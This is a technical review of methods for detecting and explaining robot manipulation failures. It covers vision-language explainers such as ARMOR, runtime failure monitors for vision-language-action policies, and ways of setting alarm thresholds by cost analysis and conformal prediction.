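A warehouse can often get success and failure labels from its system logs, but people have to write the explanations. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, a version of Qwen2.5-VL designed to learn from many such labels and a few hundred written explanations. It has two outputs, a classifier for the verdict and ordinary text for the explanation. Examples without a written explanation train only the verdict.

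ARMOR then revises its answers. In each round it receives the recording again, along with its previous verdict and explanation, and produces new ones. It runs three such chains in parallel and picks the one with the lowest uncertainty:

$$C = H_{\text{verdict}} + 0.1\,H_{\text{explanation}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The process stops when $C$ stops falling, or after four rounds.

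The table compares ARMOR with the same base model fine-tuned in the usual way on the written explanations alone. Half the examples in each test set are successes, so guessing would score 0.50 on detection. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the explanations.

| Test set | ARMOR, detection | ARMOR, explanation | Usual fine-tuning, detection | Usual fine-tuning, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
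| RLBench (simulated) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| ManiSkill (simulated) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Sparrow (warehouse) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| ARMBench (warehouse) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Detecting a failure and explaining it are different abilities. On ManiSkill, ARMOR's verdicts were almost perfect, but its explanations were barely better than the simpler model's. On RLBench, a version with the two outputs but no revision scored 0.90 for detection but only 0.46 for explanation. The full system raised detection by 2 points and explanation by 26.

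Qi and colleagues observe that during revision the explanation usually changes to fit the verdict, which is the more reliable of the two. This removes contradictions, but an explanation can agree with the verdict and still give the wrong cause.

*RoboFailRing* (Ying, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead helps the VLM by comparing the current attempt with stored failures. If the match is close enough, the system raises an alarm and sends a report to the VLM, which works out the cause and a repair. Across two simulated datasets, the system detected an average of 80% of unfamiliar failures. On real systems, the reports improved the VLM's accuracy at explaining failures by an average of 35%, which could be a relative gain or percentage points. A wrong match could mislead the VLM, since Zhao and Yang found that a false line of text can overturn a correct reading of a video.

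### What each way of grading misses

Human raters can recognize a correct explanation even when its wording is unfamiliar. In REFLECT's test, three raters marked each explanation right, wrong or unsure, and the majority decided. But a single mark may not show that an otherwise correct explanation includes an invented detail. A rater who relies on the labeled cause may also reject a different cause that contributed to the failure.

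Multiple-choice answers are easy to score exactly, but the options give the model a list of possible causes. The model can also earn points by guessing, and the test can't cover causes that aren't listed. Templates limit free-text explanations in a similar way. AHA learned from explanations written for seven kinds of failure, which Qi and colleagues regard as classification presented as free text.

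Counting shared words is worse. ROUGE-L, which Qi and colleagues report alongside the language model's grades, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual score is

$$\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the correct explanation is "the gripper closed to the left of the block." The wrong explanation "the gripper closed to the right of the block" has eight of the same nine words in the same order and scores 0.89. "It missed because it grasped too far left" is correct but shares only the word "left," so it scores 0.12.

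A language model grading the explanation should catch that error, but its grade depends on the criteria it is given. RoboFAC's grade averages correctness, relevance and completeness. An explanation with the wrong cause could score 0 for correctness, 90 for relevance and 60 for completeness, for an average of 50. ViFailback's grade also averages three qualities, which may be why poor models scored so well on it.

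The grading may also favor certain writing styles. GPT-4o graded the answers in ViFailback and was one of the models tested, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had both roles in ARMOR's comparison. GPT-4o also drafted RoboFAC's reference explanations. A model could gain a few points by writing like the grader or the reference, though people checked the references in RoboFAC and ViFailback.

### Does a fluent explanation show that the model saw the cause?

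A model can detect a failure correctly and still explain it wrongly, as one of ARMOR's own examples shows. A warehouse robot picked up a book, and the book's cover fell off. ARMOR correctly classified the attempt as a failure in every round, but never mentioned the cover. In the first round, it gave a collision as the cause and described the impact as "clearly visible." In the second and third, it said that the robot had put the item in the wrong place. A detection score would count this as a complete success.

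The untuned Qwen2.5-VL made a different mistake on another transfer. It wrote that the object wasn't visible but that the transfer seemed to have worked, judging by the robot's posture. It then correctly answered that the task had failed, so its answer didn't come from its stated reasoning. In FailBench, Gemma made up a similar explanation, describing an apple in an empty bowl, but its verdict was wrong.

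REFLECT provides the best evidence that explanations are nevertheless useful. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to plan a correction with and without an explanation of the failure, then ran the plans in simulation. Over all 100 failures, the explanation raised the number of successful corrections from 50 to 80. In one case, where a cup was blocking the coffee machine, the planner moved the cup first when it had the explanation but repeated the original plan when it didn't.

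They also tried weaker ways of producing the explanation. These are the results for the 43 execution failures, again calculated from percentages:

| What GPT-4 used to explain the failure | Explanations right | Corrections that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38 | 34 |
| Only the record from the end of each subgoal | 33 | 22 |
| A language model's own summary of the recording | 24 | 28 |
| The text record, without checking subgoals first | 20 | 26 |
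| No explanation | none | 18 |

The full method did best on both measures, but the other versions ranked differently on each. The version that used only the end of each subgoal gave more correct explanations than the two versions below it in the table, but fewer successful corrections. It might correctly explain that the pot wasn't in the gripper without mentioning that the robot had dropped it. In the version that skipped the subgoal checks, at least 6 of the 26 successful corrections followed an explanation that the raters had marked wrong, so a successful correction is only partial evidence that the explanation was right.

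Robot trials of the newer systems are weaker evidence on this point. With ViFailback-8B's help, successes rose from 32 to 47 out of 63, but the model also supplied the movements, and separate software carried them out. The trials didn't test how much the written diagnosis added on its own.

REFLECT's gain also came from simulations where GPT-4 was given true facts. ARMOR had to get its facts from video, and it got them wrong in the book example. An explanation can help a planner a great deal when the observations behind it are accurate, but a well-written explanation isn't evidence that they are.

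A developer can check whether a model is guessing by first scoring its explanations when it is told only the task and that the robot failed. If most failures in the test set are missed grasps, "the gripper missed the object" will often be right without any video. Only a higher score than this baseline when the model is also given the video suggests that it used the images.

On a working robot, the model's explanation should include a time and an observation that another sensor can check. If the model reports that the pot fell at 0:36, the gap between the gripper's fingers should have changed then. If it reports that a book went to the wrong bin, a barcode scan of the bin can show whether it did.

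## Detecting failure while the policy is still running

A runtime monitor needs to produce a new failure score each time the policy plans its next movements, often several times a second, whereas an outcome judge can take two seconds because the attempt has already ended. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a VLM with 8 billion parameters as a monitor on simulated tasks. They showed it the video so far at every step, and it took 2.3 seconds to produce each answer.

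Most runtime monitors therefore use numbers that the policy has already computed, such as its planned actions or its internal activations. They differ in what they read and in whether they need failed rollouts to learn from:

| What the monitor reads | What raises the score | Needs failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Successive action chunks | The new plan contradicts the last one | No |
| Camera input, or several sampled actions | The scene is unfamiliar, or the actions are scattered | No |
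| The policy's hidden states | They resemble past failures, or differ from the training data | Only to learn what failures look like |
| A forecast of what should happen next | The forecast is uncertain, or resembles those from past failures | Only to learn what failures look like |

A single score above the threshold flags the whole rollout, so small error rates add up. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 200 independent steps would flag 87% of successful rollouts ($1-0.99^{200}$). Studies therefore often calculate AUROC from the highest score in each rollout. They usually set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out successful rollouts to limit false alarms.

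### When successive plans disagree

A policy often plans further ahead than it moves before planning again, so two successive action chunks cover some of the same moments. When the task is going well, the two plans mostly agree about those moments. Sentinel, a monitor by Agia and colleagues, samples many chunks at every step and measures how much the predictions have changed. Its score, STAC, is a running total:

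$$S_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \mathrm{dist}(P_{j-1}, P_j)$$

Here $P_{j-1}$ and $P_j$ are the spreads of actions that two successive batches predict for the steps they share.

The original version sampled 256 chunks at a time, which takes a lot of computation with a large policy. In tests reported in *SAFE* (2025), sampling just 10 chunks took 1.5 times as long as sampling one with the VLA $\pi_0$, and 2.2 times as long with a related VLA, $\pi_0$-FAST.

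Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid this cost by comparing only the chunks that the robot actually uses. Suppose the robot carries out the first $R$ actions of a chunk before it plans again, leaving $N$ steps that both chunks cover. The score is

$$s = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,d}-a^{\text{new}}_{i,d}\right|\right)$$

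where $D$ is the number of coordinates, normally the three that give the gripper's position. The divisor $v_d$ is the distance between the highest and lowest values of coordinate $d$ in the new plan's shared steps. It has a minimum value, so that an arm that is almost still doesn't get an enormous score.

For example, take one coordinate and chunks of five positions. The old chunk is 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 cm. The robot moves to 8 and then 10, and plans again. The table compares the three remaining positions with two possible new plans:

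| | Old plan | New plan, on course | New plan, turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shared step | 12 cm | 12 cm | 12 cm |
| Second shared step | 14 cm | 14 cm | 10 cm |
| Third shared step | 16 cm | 17 cm | 8 cm |
| Average difference from old plan | | 0.33 cm | 4 cm |
| Range of new plan | | 5 cm | 4 cm |
| Score | | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Dividing by the range makes the score stricter for delicate work. A mismatch of 0.33 cm hardly matters in a 5 cm movement, but if the new plan covered only 0.5 cm, the same mismatch would score 0.67.

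Policies sometimes change their plans for good reasons, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score. Each new value is nine-tenths of the previous smoothed score plus one-tenth of the latest reading. After a steady run of 0.07, a single reading of 1.00 raises the smoothed score only to 0.16. If the readings stay at 1.00, the smoothed score takes seven rounds of planning to cover half the distance to 1.00. Smoothing therefore prevents some false alarms but also delays real ones.

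Disagreement is also more informative for some policies than others. *SAFE* reports that STAC had an AUROC of 0.85 with $\pi_0$-FAST but 0.48 with $\pi_0$, slightly worse than guessing, on simulated tasks that weren't in the data used to set its threshold. Both policies did tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark, and STAC sampled 10 chunks from each. A developer can't assume that a good result with one policy will carry over to another.

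The monitor also misses failures in which the plans agree. A robot that has stopped moving may plan to stay still every time. Agia and colleagues therefore pair STAC with a VLM that answers questions about the robot's progress from video. The VLM is slow, but a stuck robot will usually still be stuck when the answer arrives.

### Unfamiliar scenes and scattered actions

A policy may also be failing when the scene is unlike any in which it has succeeded. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, compared monitors trained only on successful runs. Two of the best measured how unfamiliar the policy's input was.

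One of them, logpZO, learns a transformation between random noise and the policy's encodings of familiar scenes. To score a new scene, it converts the scene's encoding into noise and measures the size of that noise, which should be larger for strange scenes than for familiar ones.

The other, random network distillation (RND), uses two small neural networks:

$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

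Here $o$ is the policy's encoding of the scene. The network $g$ has random weights that never change, and $f$ is trained to copy its output on scenes from successful rollouts. The score is low on similar scenes, where $f$ copies $g$ well, and higher on unfamiliar ones, because $f$ was not trained to match $g$ there.

But a policy can succeed in a scene it has never encountered. If it learned to lift a red mug, it may lift a blue one just as well. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore built a monitor, FIPER, that also checks whether the policy is uncertain what to do. It combines RND with a score based on the entropy of sampled actions:

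$$s_{\text{actions}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat{E}\left(a^{(1)}_{t+i}, \ldots, a^{(B)}_{t+i}\right)$$

The policy samples $B$ chunks of $H$ actions. For each future step, the monitor sorts the $B$ predicted positions into bins and calculates their entropy $\hat{E}$, which is low when the positions fall into a few bins.

Entropy works better here than variance because there may be more than one good way to do a task. Suppose a policy samples eight positions for a gripper that has to get past an obstacle. Four are 5 cm to the left of it and four are 5 cm to the right. In another case, the eight positions are spaced 1 cm apart between those two points. The variance is 25 cm² for the two routes and 5.25 cm² for the scattered positions, so it wrongly ranks the two routes as more uncertain. With bins 1 cm wide, the entropy is 0.69 for the two routes and 2.08 for the scattered positions.

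FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short recent period and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high. Römer and colleagues found that a total over the whole rollout, like STAC's, detects many failures largely because failed rollouts last longer.

FIPER was tested on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking them and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). Each task had its own policy, much smaller than a VLA. FIPER needed no failed rollouts to learn from, and for the real tasks it used just 10 successful ones. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC, and ranged from 0.66 on block sorting to 0.96 on chair pushing.

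The averages also depend heavily on the alarm rule:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average alarm time, as share of time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signs, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either sign | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The first row shows FIPER used as Römer and colleagues recommend. It flags about a third of successful rollouts, too many for a robot that has to call a person after each alarm. Some of those successes were in scenes the team had deliberately altered, so the rate might be lower in a stable workplace. But the team chose each method's settings by how well they worked on these same five tasks, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

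### Training a detector on hidden states

A VLA handles many tasks, so an operator may give it an instruction that the monitor's developers never tested. Measures of unfamiliarity do worse on untested tasks. *SAFE* tested a version of logpZO modified to learn from failures as well as successes. Its average AUROC fell from 0.80 on tasks in the monitor's training data ("seen" tasks) to 0.71 on tasks left out of it ("unseen" tasks).

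*SAFE* proposes detecting failure from the VLA's hidden states, the internal activations from which it computes its actions. In plots for $\pi_0$-FAST, hidden states from failing rollouts of different tasks clustered in the same region. In one rollout, they entered that region only after the robot dropped a pot. A detector that recognizes the region might therefore work on new tasks.

The simpler of SAFE's two detectors has the score

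$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

where $e_\tau$ is the hidden state at step $\tau$, $g$ is a network with one or two layers, and $\sigma$ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the network gives 0.1 for each of ten normal steps and 0.9 for each of five steps after a drop. The total is 5.5, compared with 1.5 for a success of the same length. But a slow success lasting 55 steps would also reach 5.5, so the threshold has to rise with time. SAFE-LSTM, the other version, uses a network with memory and keeps its score between 0 and 1.

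Across three VLAs and two simulated benchmarks, the simpler version (SAFE-MLP) had an average AUROC of 0.81 on seen tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones. The best alternative overall, which compares each hidden state with stored examples from successes and failures, scored 0.81 and 0.74. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with $\pi_0$, however, SAFE scored 0.73, while measuring the variance in 10 sampled gripper commands scored 0.75. The LIBERO policies had been fine-tuned on that benchmark, so its unseen tasks were new to the detector but probably not to the policy.

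SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, but collecting its training data takes a lot of work. For tests on a real Franka arm, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, for a total of 390 failures. SAFE-MLP had the highest AUROC of the monitors they compared on the arm.

### Finding the moment of failure from one label

SAFE's training data has one label per rollout. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the failure label also covers the good grasp. Labeling the exact moment of each failure would fix this, but it takes a lot of work.

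The method developed by Park and colleagues, Hide-and-Seek, instead trains the detector to find those moments. It assumes that a failed rollout contains at least one step that looks worse than anything in a successful rollout. For each pair of rollouts, the first training loss is

$$L_{\text{between}} = \max\left(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

This loss is zero only when the highest score in the failure exceeds the highest score in the success by the margin $m_r$. It says nothing about the other steps, so another loss separates the scores before and after the failure begins:

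$$L_{\text{within}} = \max\left(0,\; m_o - \bar{s}_{\text{after}} + \bar{s}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

The method takes the start of the failure to be the step with the sharpest rise in score.

For example, suppose a failed rollout scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and the highest score in a successful one is 0.3. With $m_r = 1$, the first loss is $1 - 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5$, so training continues to push the two highest scores apart. The failed rollout's scores rise most sharply at the third step, averaging 0.15 before it and 0.75 from there on. This gap of 0.60 exceeds $m_o = 0.5$, so the second loss is zero.

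Most of the accuracy comes from the first loss. With OpenVLA, it gave a balanced accuracy of 0.825 on its own, and adding the second raised this to 0.843. The second alone gave only 0.579, because the sharpest rise in the scores is meaningless until they have begun to track failure. When Park and colleagues gave every step the rollout's label and changed nothing else, balanced accuracy fell by 19 points.

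They compared the method with SAFE-MLP on simulated tasks and on a real xArm 6. The table shows balanced accuracy on seen and unseen tasks:

| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, VLABench (simulated) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
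| $\pi_{0.5}$, moving cubes (real) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, kitchen tasks (real) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Hide-and-Seek scored highest on every set of unseen tasks. SAFE-LSTM scored only 0.48 on the unseen VLABench tasks, consistent with its near-chance score on new tasks in Qiao and colleagues' study. SAFE's results depend on which version a developer uses.

These scores are averages over three threshold settings, which allow false alarms on 15, 20 or 25% of successful runs. At those limits, a robot that completes 200 picks a day would stop needlessly 30 to 50 times. Stricter thresholds would reduce these stops, but the robot would detect failures later and miss more of them.

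Hide-and-Seek takes about a millisecond per step. With OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the VLM monitor. But the VLM was at a disadvantage because a single "failure" answer flagged the whole rollout. Requiring several in a row might have improved its score.

### Hidden states without failed rollouts

A team that can't afford to collect failures can compare hidden states with those from the policy's own training data. Seligmann and colleagues use a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of features is from its average relative to how much those features normally vary:

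$$s = \max_k\; (f_k-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(f_k-\mu_k)$$

The policy computes each planned action $k$ from a feature vector $f_k$. The average of $f_k$ over the training data is $\mu_k$, and $\Sigma_k$ describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, a reading 4 units from the average scores 4 if the standard deviation is 2, while a reading 2 units away scores 16 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

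Policies such as $\pi_{0.5}$ start from random noise and refine it into actions, so their features vary even when the scene doesn't. Seligmann and colleagues use the same noise every time to remove this variation. The monitor doesn't need training, but it needs one pass through the policy's training data, which took about an hour for one task.

The complete monitor, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm if either this distance or the disagreement between chunks is too high, whereas FIPER requires both of its signs. VLA-FAIL's two signals tend to catch different failures. Disagreement works well when the arm moves erratically, while the distance works better when the policy keeps repeating a failed movement or falls back on a standard movement that doesn't suit the scene.

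Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector with $\pi_{0.5}$ and a smaller VLA, X-VLA, on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts of each policy per task. Its AUPRC, which can't be compared with AUROC, ranged from 0.63 to 0.96 with $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 0.86 to 1.00 with X-VLA.

Combining two signals can also make detection worse. On a kitchen task with $\pi_{0.5}$, disagreement alone scored 0.99 and distance alone scored 0.62. The combination scored 0.74, presumably because the distance added false alarms. VLA-FAIL lengthened each round of planning from 77 to 78 milliseconds with $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 136 to 139 milliseconds with X-VLA.

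### Comparing the task with a forecast

World models can also serve as monitors. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained one only on successful work. It predicts a range for each number in a compressed version of the next camera images, and the failure score is the average width of those ranges:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i$$

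where $\sigma_i$ is the predicted standard deviation of number $i$. The model should be confident during familiar work and uncertain otherwise.

The real-world test used a two-armed robot handling cables in a data center. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the results don't show how well the monitor would work with a learned policy. The monitor correctly classified 95.1% of failures and 87.9% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.92. But the test included only nine failures and seven successes, so the monitor's lead over logpZO in overall accuracy, 92.0% to 89.3%, is equivalent to less than half a run.

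In one recording, the uncertainty rose as the robot tried to grasp a cable, including during attempts that the operator abandoned harmlessly. It rose rapidly before the robot dropped the cable, then returned to normal once the cable was out of view, because an idle, empty gripper is a familiar input. A monitor that cleared its alarm whenever the uncertainty fell would therefore report no problem just after the failure.

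*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts for long tasks, where the meaning of an image depends on what the robot has already done. A block on the table is normal before a grasp but a sign of failure after a lift. A world model uses recent images and the policy's next action chunk to predict a compressed version of the images to come. A second network computes the failure score from the whole series of predictions. It learns from successful and failed rollouts, with one label per rollout.

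The table compares Foresight with SAFE-LSTM on simulated tasks of increasing length:

| Tasks | Average steps | Foresight, AUROC | Foresight, balanced accuracy | SAFE-LSTM, AUROC | SAFE-LSTM, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Both monitors do worse on longer tasks, but Foresight's lead in balanced accuracy is largest on the longest ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 across four combinations of arm and policy on real robots. Zhang and colleagues split the rollouts at random, so these tests don't measure performance on unseen tasks. They also report balanced accuracy at whichever false-alarm setting gave the best result.

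Foresight doesn't read the policy's hidden states, so it could in principle work with a policy it wasn't trained on. On the real robot, this worked in one direction. A detector trained on rollouts from $\pi_{0.5}$ had an AUROC of 0.94 on rollouts from ACT, a smaller policy, but one trained on ACT had an AUROC of only 0.56 on $\pi_{0.5}$. Zhang and colleagues suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ often recovers from mistakes, and that ACT's rollouts contain few such recoveries, so a detector trained on them might classify recoveries as failures.

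A transfer from $\pi_0$-FAST to OpenVLA gave a stranger result, an AUROC of 0.64 with a balanced accuracy of 0.90. With a fixed threshold, that balanced accuracy would require an AUROC of at least 0.80. Foresight's threshold changes during the task, so its accuracy must depend heavily on when a score occurs as well as how high it is.

World models also need more computing power than the other monitors. Ward and colleagues' model produces more than nine scores a second, but it runs on an H100, a data-center GPU. Zhang and colleagues say delay is a main limitation of Foresight, particularly for tasks that need fast reactions.

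### A confident policy with the wrong object

Suppose a policy is told to pick up the red block but reaches smoothly for the blue one. STAC stays low because successive plans agree, and RND stays low because both blocks are familiar. The sampled actions also all lead to the same place. A world model that takes the planned actions as input can correctly predict that the gripper will close on the blue block. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that ignores its instruction or confidently stops.

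A detector trained on failures has a better chance of detecting that the robot has picked up the wrong object, provided its training examples include that mistake and the policy's hidden states differ when it happens. They may not differ if the policy has misread the instruction, because its internal state may be the same as when it correctly picks up a blue block.

Detecting this failure requires comparing the objects with the instruction. A monitor could track which object is in the gripper and where the others are, then check whether that matches what the task requires. It would detect that the gripper was holding the blue block, contrary to the instruction, as soon as the fingers closed, even if the motion was smooth. But the monitor depends on separate software to identify and locate the objects. If that software mistakes one block for the other, or the gripper hides the block it is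 holding, the monitor could miss the mistake as well.

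## Setting the alarm threshold

The best alarm threshold for a runtime monitor depends on how often the robot fails, how serious each kind of mistake is and how early the alarm has to come. A threshold that suits one robot may be useless on another that runs the same monitor.

### How often the robot fails

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successes. The table compares 1,000 attempts by a robot that rarely fails with 1,000 by one that fails half the time.

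| | 50 failures | 500 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 45 | 450 |
| False alarms | 95 | 50 |
| Precision | 32% | 90% |
| Attempts without an alarm that failed | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

On the reliable robot, about two alarms in three are false, so an operator may start to ignore them, but an attempt without an alarm has almost certainly succeeded. On the unreliable robot, an alarm is usually right, but one in ten attempts without an alarm has failed.

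Research test sets often contain far more failures than a working robot should produce. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, ran a VLA on a simulated benchmark where it failed 58% of attempts. They give a formula for the lowest precision that a monitor can have:

$$\text{precision} \ge \frac{\pi b}{\pi b + (1-\pi)a}$$

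Here $\pi$ is the share of attempts that fail, $b$ is the smallest share of failures that the monitor catches, and $a$ is its highest false-alarm rate. With $b = 0.35$ and $a = 0.20$, their lower bound on precision was 71%. For a robot that fails 5% of the time, the same $a$ and $b$ give a lower bound of only 8%.

### What each mistake costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the current attempt will fail. If the monitor raises an alarm, the expected cost of a mistake is $(1-p)C_{\text{false}}$. If it stays silent, the expected cost is $pC_{\text{missed}}$. An alarm is cheaper when $pC_{\text{missed}} > (1-p)C_{\text{false}}$, which rearranges to

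$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

If a needless stop wastes 1 minute and a missed failure leads to 19 minutes of cleanup, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of failure is above 5%. This calculation should count only the cleanup time that an alarm would save. If stopping the robot saves only half of it, the 19 minutes becomes 9.5, and the threshold rises to about 10%.

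The same costs can decide between two thresholds. Suppose a loose threshold catches 90% of failures with 10% false alarms, and a strict one catches 70% with 2% false alarms. For the robot with 50 failures in 1,000 attempts, the total costs in minutes are:

| Cost of a missed failure | No monitor | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 minutes | 950 | 190 | 304 |
| 2 minutes | 100 | 105 | 49 |

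The loose threshold is the better choice when failures are serious, even though most of its alarms are false, but using it is worse than having no monitor when failures are minor.

The cost rule needs a true probability of failure, and most monitors don't output one. SAFE-MLP's score is a running total that can exceed 1. Even when a score stays between 0 and 1, the risk it corresponds to depends on the share of failures in the data. A score that corresponds to a 50% risk in a dataset with equal numbers of successes and failures corresponds to a 5% risk on a robot that fails 5% of the time. With a good number of failed rollouts, a developer can estimate the true risk by grouping held-out rollouts with similar scores, counting the failures in each group, and correcting for the robot's real failure rate.

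### A threshold from successful rollouts

Conformal prediction needs only successes. The developer chooses a permitted false-alarm rate $a$, then follows four steps:

1. Record $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Find the highest score in each rollout.
3. Sort these $n$ values from lowest to highest.
4. Use the value at rank $k$ as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$$

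The brackets mean rounding up. With 50 rollouts and a permitted rate of 10%, $51 \times 0.9 = 45.9$, so the threshold is the 46th value.

Suppose the robot then succeeds on another attempt under the same conditions. The attempt's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%, whatever the distribution of the scores. This is the chance for the whole attempt, so it doesn't grow with the number of steps.

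A lower false-alarm rate requires more rollouts. A rate of 5% requires at least 19, because $20 \times 0.95 = 19$, which makes the threshold the highest of the 19 values. With 18 rollouts, the formula still gives a rank of 19, but there are only 18 values. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes for setting each threshold in their tests on a real robot, so they couldn't set a rate below about 7%.

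The 9.8% is also an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that the developer might have recorded. A set that happens to contain low scores produces a threshold that is too low. With 50 rollouts, the threshold's true false-alarm rate has a 43% chance of being above 10% and an 11% chance of being above 15%. Recording more rollouts narrows this spread.

### A threshold that changes during the attempt

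Some scores rise even when the robot is doing well, because they are running totals. A constant threshold has to allow for the highest scores at the end of a successful attempt, which makes it too high to catch a failure near the start. *SAFE* therefore uses a threshold that changes with time:

$$\text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful rollouts at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the allowance above that average. One way to set the allowance is to measure how much the successful scores spread out at each step, $\sigma_t$, and find how far each calibration rollout $i$ rises above the average:

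$$D_i = \max_t \frac{s_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The developer sorts the values of $D_i$, picks one with the same rank formula, and calls it $q$. The allowance is then $h_t = q\sigma_t$. With $q = 2$, for example:

| Step | Average score | Spread | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

A failing rollout that scores 3.5 at step 20 sets off the alarm immediately. With a constant threshold of 5.6, the alarm would not go off until the score had risen by another 2.1.

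Each rollout still contributes one number, so the ranking argument still holds. But the average and spread should come from different rollouts than the values of $D_i$, because a rollout used to compute the average will usually be closer to it than a new one. Römer and colleagues split their successful rollouts into two parts for this reason. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both of its scores are too high, so its false-alarm rate can't exceed the limit set for either one.

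### What the guarantee covers

The ranking argument assumes that the successes are exchangeable, meaning that the new one could equally well have been any of those in the calibration set. This is reasonable if the robot keeps doing the same mix of tasks, in the same conditions, with the same policy. The guarantee then limits the average false-alarm rate across successful attempts. It doesn't cover:

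- Missed failures. A monitor that outputs random numbers can meet a 10% limit on false alarms, but it will catch only about 10% of failures.
- Individual tasks. Suppose a robot succeeds equally often at ten tasks. The monitor could raise a false alarm on every success at one of them and on none at the others, and the average would still be 10%.
- Changed conditions, such as a new instruction, different lighting or an updated policy.

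*SAFE* says that an alarm at a permitted rate of $a$ declares a failure with "nominal confidence" $1-a$. This is easy to misread as the chance that the attempt is failing. In the example with 50 failures, $a$ was 10%, so the nominal confidence was 90%, but only 32% of alarms were correct.

Conditions often change while a robot is in use. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) compares robot data to a time series whose distribution can drift, which breaks exchangeability. Treating each rollout as a single example solves the problem of related steps within a rollout, but not the problem of changes between rollouts, such as a workshop getting darker over several weeks.

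Setting a threshold is a particular problem for monitors that measure unfamiliarity. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that a change in what the robot observes isn't in itself a reliable sign that a generalist policy is about to fail.

### Why some limits are only approximate

Small departures from the procedure can also weaken the guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks the objects in a scene and compares their movements and relative positions with those in demonstrations. Its threshold is an ordinary percentile, without the correction that turns $n$ into $n+1$, so the paper calls the resulting limit approximate. For a permitted rate of 10%, leaving out the correction could mean using the 45th of 50 values instead of the 46th, which raises the expected false-alarm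 rate from 9.8% to 11.8%. With only 10 rollouts, the rate would rise from 9% to 18%.

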